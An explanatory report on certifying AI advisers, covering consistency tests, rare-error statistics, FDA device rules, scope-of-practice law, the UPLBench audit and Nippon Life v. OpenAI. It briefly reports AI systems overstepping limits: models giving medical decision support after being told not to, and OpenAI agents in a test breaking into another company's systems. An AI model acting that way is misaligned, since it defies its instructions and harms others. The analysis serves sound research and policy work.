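Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged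 85.8% on this stricter measure.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The best models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. This is mildly good news for certifiers, because recurring errors are easier to find than random ones.

These scores probably understate how well the models do on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models had gotten wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. But 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters to anyone who photographs a foreclosure notice and asks a chatbot for the deadline.

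To test advice, a certifier could ask each question several times, in several wordings, and count the system as correct only if it is right every time. This would take more computing but hardly any more expert time, provided that software could mark the answers.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

An average score can hide the most serious errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing examinations but sometimes chose "prohibited" options, which are actions a doctor must avoid. A certifier could refuse any system that made such an error, but it would then need to know how likely a system that made none in testing is to make one later.

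Suppose that a system makes a serious error in a share p of consultations, and that the certifier tests n independent cases. The chance of seeing no serious error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a certifier who finds no serious errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious error is below 1%. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), five clean runs show only that the rate is below 45%, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 10%.

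| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in a million consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The error rates in the table are upper limits. A system that gave no seriously wrong advice in 300 test cases may well have an error rate far below 1 in 100, but a test of that size can't show it. More than 40 million people reportedly ask ChatGPT about health each day. If the error rate were at the 1% limit, more than 400,000 of them would get seriously wrong advice.

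A dangerous system also has a fair chance of passing. A system that makes serious errors in 0.5% of consultations, or 5,000 in a million, would get through 300 cases without one about 22% of the time. If its maker could submit five equally bad versions, and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 72% of the time. A certifier would have to limit retakes or count the failures of earlier versions.

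The rule also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of real consultations and that the reviewers catch every serious error. If reviewers miss half of the serious errors, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. If the 300 cases are 30 scenarios repeated with different names, they provide little more evidence than 30 cases would.

Passing a human examination doesn't show that a new doctor's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 either, but no single doctor advises a million people. An AI system can attempt 30,000 test cases quickly, but at ten minutes per answer, marking them would take an expert 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

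### How much better tests could help

Defenders of certification can reply that this discredits only cheap tests, and that a certifier could use better ones. The evidence for that reply is mixed and varies by improvement.

Detailed marking schemes written by experts look promising because software can apply them. Zhao and colleagues' automated marker agreed with the majority of three doctors on 94.5% of 1,296 judgements, about as often as one doctor agreed with the others. The doctors disagreed most about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, so even a perfect marker would leave some uncertainty there. Lasik and colleagues' automated marker was more lenient than their medical experts, accepting 270 of 743 answers while the experts accepted 220. A certifier could reasonably let software mark most answers and have experts check a sample, along with any answer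 that might be dangerous.

A certifier can deal with leaks by keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of their questions for this reason. Secrecy does less to stop developers from training to the test, because they will soon learn the format, so a certifier would also have to vary the form of its questions.

With simulated clients, a certifier could hold thousands of conversations overnight, but they matched real people poorly in the best direct test, in which Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with AI models playing patients. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more than the real people had. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. People were only slightly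 more likely to choose well in scenarios where the simulated patients did, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. Later simulations may be more lifelike, particularly if the simulated client forgets things and volunteers only part of the story, but certifiers should check them against people before basing a certificate on them. For now, human actors, whom medical examiners already use, are a safer choice.

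Changing the test can also show that an AI system is better than it looked. Kucharski describes a dispute over how often a consumer health AI fails to recognise urgent cases. Researchers who examined the headline failure rate found that it depended heavily on the test's format. If they are right, an unrealistic test could keep a useful adviser off the market as well as let a bad one onto it.

Supervised pilots come closest to testing the advice people will actually receive. McKinney and colleagues describe how hospitals could first test a system on past cases, then run it "silently" on current patients without acting on its answers, and finally compare it with ordinary care in a randomised trial. Raji suggests collecting the questions people ask a system during a pilot and having a group of testers try to provoke bad answers. These ideas are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that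 systems that pass such pilots later give better advice than systems that fail them.

The most practical improvement may be a trial with ordinary users before each major release, as Bean and colleagues recommend. They collected the data for their own trial in less than eight weeks and paid participants about £2,900 in total, although writing the scenarios and marking the answers would have cost more. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials of models still in active development were no more out of date than other kinds of study, so when researchers test old models, it is largely by choice. A certifier could repeat a trial of this size for every important update. With 600 responses per system, the trial would show whether people make better decisions with the adviser than without it. But even if none of those responses contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about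 0.5%. To find rarer errors, someone would have to review real consultations after the system was in use.

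## How medical device law certifies software for an intended use

The third premise of the case for separate certification is that an authority can certify something definite and keep it within its domain. Regulators have tried to do this with software for decades under medical device law. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Each authorisation covers one product for the purpose its maker stated, and none certifies the product as competent in medicine.

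### From intended use to market

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. A spreadsheet that multiplies numbers is not a device, but it would become one if a company sold it for calculating insulin doses. Regulators determine the intended use mainly from the maker's labels and advertising, but they can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it.

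The next step is to find the product's risk class. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most of them need no review before sale. Class II products carry moderate risk and usually have to meet "special controls" for their type, such as a particular performance test. Class III is for products whose failure could kill or seriously injure, such as replacement heart valves. The class largely decides which of three routes to market the maker must take:

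| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already lawfully on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the old one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, but no similar device exists | General rules and new special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective |
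| Premarket approval | High risk | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use |

Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that 84 of the 86 AI devices authorised between April and June 2026 did so. The other two, one of which assesses burn wounds, took the De Novo route. De Novo review takes longer and usually requires studies, but the special controls that the first maker helps to establish then apply to later competitors.

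Showing that a device matches an older one is a weak test of whether it helps patients. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices, in which researchers found that only three had been tested for an effect on patients' health. If the older device also got to market by matching a still older one, a gap in the original evidence can carry over to every later device. Weak testing matters more for software that advises patients, who may act on the advice without asking anyone else, than for software that measures a lump on a scan, where a doctor decides what to do about the measurement.

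Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* describes an analysis of about 1,000 AI devices that found many recalls within a year of clearance. Most of the recalled devices from public companies had never been clinically tested. These findings reflect poorly on the review before sale, but researchers could do the analysis only because device law creates a public record of failures. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. There seems to be no similar public record or reporting requirement for bad advice about foreclosure.

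### Grading the risk of an answer

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators in several countries coordinate their rules, has a finer scheme for software. IMDRF (2014) crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with the weight that the software's output carries in the decision. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients and category I the least:

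| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents this as a possible framework, so it doesn't replace the three legal classes. A chatbot that told the homeowner ibuprofen can interfere with her blood-pressure tablets would be informing the management of a non-critical condition, which is category I. If she had crushing chest pain and it told her whether to call an ambulance, it would be driving the management of a critical condition, which is category III.

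The grid works well when the maker knows the row and the column in advance. A chatbot that accepts any question could belong in any of the nine cells. The user may not know the row either, since someone who asks about a sudden headache often wants to find out whether it is serious. A later guide, IMDRF (2025), examines software hazards in more detail, but it also ties them to the device's design and intended use.

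### The exemption for clinical decision support

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of readings from a sensor.
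2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Under the rule on inputs, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. A photograph also becomes a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A chatbot could therefore be exempt if it read a doctor's description of a rash, but not if it analysed a picture of the rash.

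The recommendation must support the professional's judgement, not replace it. Strictly, software that gives one answer instead of a list of options fails this criterion. But under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. It may also estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack, but not the risk over the next 24 hours.

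This leniency followed complaints about the previous guidance, from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it added conditions that were not in the statute. The FDA revised it without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The new policy fits language models awkwardly because the maker normally decides whether its product qualifies, and an overconfident model may offer one option where a careful doctor would see several.

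The criterion on independent review is probably the hardest for a general-purpose model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the studies that tested it, as well as a warning when information about the patient is missing. In one of its examples, a tool for planning care after a mammogram still counts as a device, although its maker trained it on 100,000 cases, because the doctor can't see which facts influenced the recommendation. A chatbot can cite a guideline, but it may not have based its answer on that guideline. Software for emergencies also fails this criterion, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check its advice and is more likely to follow it blindly.

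### The same answer for a doctor and a patient

Suppose a company's chatbot receives the homeowner's list of medicines and her latest blood pressure reading. It replies that ibuprofen may make her new tablets less effective and strain her kidneys, and suggests paracetamol instead.

If the company sells the chatbot to doctors, this function could well be exempt. The input is text and one reading, with no image or sensor pattern, and the FDA lists alerts about drug interactions among its examples of exempt functions. If the reply links to the current drug label and the company explains how the system works, the doctor can check the advice before she passes it on, and the company would need no FDA review.

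If the company sells the same chatbot to patients, the chatbot is a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. The company might still avoid a review, since under other policies the FDA does not enforce its rules for some low-risk functions. It would also have less official help deciding what evidence to collect. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), though the decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still links to the international version.

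It is reasonable to treat the two readers differently because a doctor is more likely to notice a mistake. But the exemption does not establish whether the answer is right. The doctors' version could reach thousands of clinics without an independent test of its competence, and the only safeguard would be doctors checking its answers.

### Changes agreed in advance

A device maker normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. AI developers change their products often, so Congress allowed an alternative in 2022. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the likely effects on patients. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The consultancy Innolitics compares this to software development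 in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved" (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Of the 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 12 had records that mentioned such a plan.

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is one product with a change plan. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it gives patients instructions about insulin under a treatment plan set by their health professional. The FDA's clearance letter lets the company make changes consistent with the change plan, but a major change to the intended use would still need a new submission.

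Bressman and colleagues' licensing scheme could use such plans instead of a fixed yearly retest. The maker and the regulator could agree beforehand which updates need a new test and what score is good enough. But a plan covers only changes that the maker can foresee. A company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model may have little say over when or how that model changes. The company could repeat its tests on each new version before using it, as long as the supplier kept the old version running in the meantime.

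### Products that are only partly devices

Many products combine medical functions with others. If an app calculates insulin doses and also suggests recipes, the FDA reviews the dose calculator as a device but does not judge the recipes. It may still ask whether the recipe function could make the calculator less safe, for instance by passing it the wrong amount of carbohydrate. The FDA applies the same approach to products that combine device functions with exempt decision support.

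The FDA could authorise a chatbot's advice on medicines, leave its answers about foreclosure and tax to other authorities, and check only whether those answers interfered with the medical ones. This may be the most useful idea in device law for anyone who wants to certify AI advisers by domain, because no single authority would have to judge the whole product.

The rule is easiest to apply when different parts of the software do different jobs. In a general-purpose model, the same parameters produce every answer, and the user moves between functions by changing the subject. The homeowner might discuss foreclosure for an hour and then mention that she has stopped taking her tablets to save money. It isn't clear whether a reply about her budget would belong to the medical function. The earlier conversation might also affect how well the model detects the danger. A certifier would have to test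 long, mixed conversations, because separate tests of medical and legal questions could miss that effect.

UpDoc avoids much of this difficulty by separating the functions. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared the app in the same category as ordinary drug dose calculators. The design suits insulin adjustment, which doctors can reduce to rules. It would be much harder to copy for diagnosis, or for advice on whether to fight a foreclosure, where most of the skill lies in interpreting messy facts.

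### Chatbots with no medical claim

A developer that sells a general assistant without making medical claims for it can stay outside device law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, found that two popular language models readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates, across a range of clinical scenarios. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that they did so even when the researchers had told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. The FDA does not exempt decision support for emergencies from device regulation.

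The study shows that instructing the two models to avoid medical decisions was a poor way to confine them to other domains, though newer models may follow such instructions better. It does not show that either model was an illegal device, because legal status depends on what the maker intends, not on the output alone.

Developers also seem to be warning users less. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of models' answers to 500 medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Disclaimers may not have protected many people, but they were consistent with the claim that the product was not for medical use.

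The claim is harder to defend for a product built around health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026) suggested that professional use could bring it under FDA regulation. *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile, 2026) goes further, arguing that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health as a device because its intended use already includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people for care. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about chatbots that behave like therapists.

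Judging products by their behaviour would close much of the gap, but the rule would be hard to limit. People also look up symptoms in search engines, and a developer can't easily prove that a general assistant is safe for every medical question someone might ask. It seems reasonable to cover only products that invite health questions, though that would still leave out the homeowner's chatbot, which she uses for everything.

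The present rule also gives companies a reason to be vague, because they may have to prove a medical benefit only if they claim a specific one. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

### Intended purpose in Europe

European Union law also starts from the purpose the maker states in the product's labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. It has no close equivalent of the American exemption for doctors' software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into at least class IIa, which means an independent "notified body" must assess it before sale. In 2017 the EU's highest court held, under an earlier law, that a software function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a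 medical device. A company could therefore sell the ibuprofen warning to doctors in the United States without review, but would probably need certification to sell it in Europe.

General-purpose models are also hard to certify under this system. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* considers companies that adapt such a model to a specific medical task. These companies must support safety claims about a product whose main component was not trained for any particular task.

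The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Medical AI counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, so a chatbot with no medical purpose would generally not qualify by this route either. The duties do not yet bind makers of AI medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

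### Examining devices like clinicians

In September 2026 a US government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI, and it appears not to have authorised one by early December. This seems to conflict with the claim by UpDoc's maker that UpDoc is the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. The explanation may be that UpDoc's language model only converses with patients and does not set the dose. Either way, the FDA has not authorised a general-purpose model to give medical advice. It has given a few generative tools "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

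The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee has discussed generative AI at two meetings. In November 2024, it discussed how to oversee devices that use generative AI for as long as they are in use. Innolitics traces the FDA's later discussion paper to that meeting. In November 2025, the committee discussed mental health, and experts raised concerns about people relying on unregulated chatbots for support.

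The discussion paper, published in August 2026, considers moving device review closer to the way medicine assesses doctors. DHInsights quotes the FDA's reasoning that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. A chatbot can't be tested on every possible question, just as doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet. The paper cites Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's licensing framework but would adapt the idea to device law instead of creating a licence.

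Under this approach, the maker would test the finished product as users encounter it, not just the underlying model. The FDA suggests ten areas for testing, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions. A chatbot could fail by sending everyone to hospital or by reassuring someone who is seriously ill. Riskier products would also need stronger clinical evidence, which could come from past cases, silent trials alongside normal care, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases or a prospective study.

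The risk would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rank. Products for patients might rank higher than the same products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

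These tests would come much closer to measuring advisory competence than a comparison with an older device does. The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because trials before launch can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring could also catch the rarer errors that trials miss. But the first patients would bear more of the risk, and monitoring protects later ones only if somebody learns what happened and can withdraw the product quickly.

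None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that they gave conflicting advice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states decide who may practise medicine, so an FDA-authorised chatbot might still need a state's permission to treat patients on its own.

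## Scope of practice and the advice reserved to licensed people

US states already separate the domains for human advisers by giving each profession's licence its own scope of practice. An authority could use the same method to keep an AI system within one domain. Its success would depend on how well the boundaries work for people and whether they apply to software.

### Broad licences and narrow ones

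A US medical licence covers all of medicine. A psychiatrist could lawfully take out an appendix, but no hospital would let her, because hospitals grant each doctor privileges for particular procedures. Employers and patients also look for specialty certificates, and a doctor who harms someone by attempting work beyond her competence risks being sued and losing her licence. A law licence is just as broad. Professional rules require lawyers to have the knowledge and skill a case needs, but a divorce lawyer may take on a homeowner's foreclosure case if she studies the subject first.

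Other licences specify what the holder may do. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with extra training in diagnosis and treatment, qualify to care for a particular group such as families or children. Some states let them work independently, and others require an agreement with a doctor. Utah's licensed paralegal practitioners may advise on certain family, eviction and debt-collection cases. A US financial adviser who has passed only the Series 6 examination may sell mutual funds but not individual shares. Tax advice is hardly reserved, since most states let anyone prepare tax returns for money.

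A broad licence is a poor model for AI systems that guess at an answer when they should refer the person to someone else. A narrow licence relies less on the holder's judgement, because someone else has decided in advance which cases are suitable.

Narrow licences for people exist largely because a paralegal practitioner can train faster and more cheaply than a lawyer. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because a general-purpose model has already trained on material from every domain. A narrow licence for AI would instead shorten testing, since a certifier can collect good evidence about replies to foreclosure notices in Ohio much sooner than about the whole of law. The authority could then widen the scope as evidence came in, roughly as many states have done for nurse practitioners.

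### What happened when nurses did more

In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, allowed its nurse practitioners to treat patients without a doctor's supervision. The economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen, in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), studied about 1.1 million visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments over the next three years. Departments tend to send sicker people to doctors, which would skew a direct comparison of the two groups, so Chan and Chen compared patients by how many nurse practitioners were on duty when they arrived. Patients who arrive when more are on duty are more likely to see one, for reasons that have little to do with how ill they are.

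On average, seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor made the visit 11% longer and raised preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days by 20%. But performance varied more within each profession than between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would do better than a randomly chosen doctor about 38% of the time.

In an older trial, however, patients who saw nurse practitioners were about as healthy after six months as those who saw doctors. Mary Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients to one or the other for primary care, and gave the nurse practitioners the same authority as the doctors. Among patients with high blood pressure, those who saw nurse practitioners had slightly lower diastolic readings (82 against 85 mmHg). But the trial included only seven nurse practitioners, and six months is a short time for poor care to damage someone's health.

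Both results could easily be right. Managing a known condition mostly means following good routines, while emergency care requires working out what is wrong with a stranger. If so, a safe scope depends on the kind of situation at least as much as on the domain. Extending an AI's licence from blood pressure checks to chest pain would be a large step, even though both are medicine.

Chan and Chen's 38% also suggests that a licence is a rough guide to an individual's ability. Authorities accept this because they can't test every doctor and nurse on everything they do. They could test an AI system much more thoroughly, since one round of tests covers every copy of it.

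### Information, advice and unauthorised practice

Scope rules need some way to stop people who have no licence. In law, the ban on unauthorised practice does this job.

American states have not always had such bans. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court refused to accept a court paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the rule protected litigants against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century companies began to do legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

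Although the details differ between states, non-lawyers may generally give legal information but may not apply the law to another person's situation or draft their court papers. People may represent themselves. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* says these bans exist because clients of non-lawyers lack the usual protections. A non-lawyer has no professional duty to keep a client's secrets, and usually can't commit legal malpractice, because no lawyer-client relationship exists. Critics suspect the bans also protect lawyers' incomes, and lawyers make more of the complaints about violations than consumers do.

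US finance has a similar distinction. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser, as long as the newsletter did not tailor its advice to any reader's finances. A chatbot that bases its advice on the homeowner's account balance would not meet that condition.

Courts have also applied the legal rule to software. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and other documents, amounted to the practice of law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. The exemption made a useful product legal again, but it required no evidence of the product's quality.

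### How often chatbots give reserved advice

Nel Escher and colleagues, who carried out the audit just mentioned, built UPLBench, a benchmark based on the line between information and advice. They started from 65 cases in which courts had found unauthorised practice, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. The cases came from 33 state and federal forums.

In one case, a company in Ohio charged a couple $995 and drafted a paper for them to file in their own foreclosure case. A court permanently barred the company from giving legal advice in Ohio and ordered it to refund the fee. For the benchmark, Escher and colleagues retold the couple's situation in the first person and had them ask which documents to file, then for help writing them, and then for other authorities to cite. Under the marking rules, which follow the court's reasoning, a chatbot may explain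 how foreclosure works and list the usual options ("you could"), but it may not recommend a filing based on the couple's details ("you should"), supply a template or cite particular authorities.

The researchers gave the 65 cases to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They ran each conversation three times with the user's state and three times without it, and each conversation produced three replies:

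65 cases × 23 models × 3 replies × 3 repetitions × 2 versions = 26,910 responses.

Another AI model marked the responses, because marking them by hand would have taken about 31 weeks of full-time work. It classified 58.4% of them as containing reserved advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Among fields of law, immigration had the lowest rate, at 52%.

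Escher and colleagues wrote the requests to elicit exactly what courts had forbidden, and one offending passage was enough to fail a response, even with a disclaimer, so these percentages do not describe ordinary conversations about law. The AI marker was also imperfect, agreeing with a legal expert on 85% of 150 responses in a pilot. If it wrongly failed 15% of acceptable responses and wrongly passed 15% of unacceptable ones, an observed rate of 58.4% would mean a true rate of about 62%, so marking errors probably don't change the overall finding.

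Newer models gave reserved advice more often. To see whether this could be chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the release dates among the models, and a rise as strong as the real one appeared in only 0.38% of the shuffles. They also report that newer models refer users to lawyers less often, but the evidence for this is weaker, because a fall as strong as the real one appeared in 7.7% of the shuffles, above the usual 5% threshold.

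The chatbot still mentioned a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0% of responses, and firmly recommended one in 61.5%. At least 39% of all responses must therefore have contained both reserved advice and a referral. In 22 of the 23 models, the referral rate fell between the first reply and the second, typically by about 13 percentage points, so a certifier who looked only at opening replies would overestimate how often the models make referrals.

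Company policy probably explains part of the rise in advice. In its published principles, Anthropic told its models in 2023 to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, it says its chatbot can be like a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave reserved advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it, and had the higher rate in 60 of the 65 cases. Fable is also a much more capable model, which could explain some of the difference.

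The same problem affects the longer trend. Anyone can download the 14 oldest models, many of which are small, while all six commercial chatbots are among the nine newest models. A model with a billion parameters may stay within the law mainly because it can't write a usable court paper. The trend therefore shows that the models people use have moved into work reserved for lawyers, but not how much of this change the companies chose.

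UPLBench does not measure the quality of a chatbot's advice. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score, and one that saved a couple's house with an excellent filing would fail. A certifier could use such a benchmark to check that a system stays within its scope, but would need other tests to check its competence there.

### What four lawyers thought of the advice

To assess quality, Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to read ten conversations each. One lawyer specialised in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury.

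The lawyers' most general complaint was that the chatbots did not ask for the facts they needed. For example, clients who have been in car accidents tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. A human lawyer would draw out the rest, but the chatbots did not ask about possible neurological injuries.

The chatbots also accepted the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of their house, several of the strongest models suggested legal steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer thought it was most important to understand the owners' finances. They might qualify for an alternative to foreclosure, or do better to delay the sale just long enough to sell the house themselves at a higher price. The homeowner with the tax bill could easily get this kind of answer, which might be correct about how to stop the sale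 and still leave her worse off.

Some of the advice was risky in itself. One chatbot drafted a letter that threatened to report an insurer to the state regulator, which a lawyer said might amount to extortion. Others suggested opening demands that were too low, or gave immigrants incomplete lists of the documents they needed for their applications. One chatbot offered to fill in an immigration form and asked whether the user had overstayed a visa or been arrested. A lawyer would have to keep the answers confidential, but the chatbot's maker has no such professional duty.

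The lawyers approved of some parts of the answers, including encouragement to seek help and lists of places to find it. Their comments are plausible and fit what Bean and colleagues found when people used chatbots for medical decisions. But the sample is small, drawn from only six of the 65 court cases. The lawyers read each court's decision and saw the researchers' labels before giving their opinions, which may have made them more critical. They also had no human advice to compare with the chatbots' answers. Forty readings can show how legal advice goes wrong, but not how often, or whether people would have done better with no help.

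### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

No court seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot's maker practises law when the chatbot advises someone. A pending case in federal court in Chicago may lead to a decision.

Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her the settlement prevented it. According to the insurer, she uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied in February 2025. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that by the insurer's count she also filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help. She brought a new lawsuit as well.

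In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for $10.3 million. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, practised law without a licence, and helped Dela Torre abuse the court's procedures.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. In its filing, quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither has nor uses any legal knowledge or skill. On this view, ChatGPT is a research tool, Dela Torre was practising law for herself, as she was entitled to do, and the judge in her own case was the one to decide whether her arguments were any good. OpenAI adds that its users agree not to treat the chatbot's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

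Nippon Life replies that it sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a maker is responsible for its tool. It also tries to show intent by citing a test in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon Life argues is hard to reconcile with the claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words.

The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Kalish, so the only ruling on the substance of these events is the one against Dela Torre's motion. Kalish also notes that Nippon Life relied on an older Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although the state's 1917 law against corporations providing legal services looks like the obvious one to use against OpenAI. If OpenAI wins because it is not the kind of "person" the older law covers, the decision may offer little guidance on the 1917 law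 or on other states.

The argument about persons is weaker than it first sounds. A book of legal forms isn't a person and isn't thought to practise law, but unlike a chatbot, it can't read a customer's letters and tell her what to file. Whether something counts as unauthorised practice usually depends on the service rather than the medium, and the Texas court readily applied the law to a program. However, OpenAI is right that Dela Torre chose what to file, and a judge could reasonably hold her responsible without deciding whether the chatbot had advised her.

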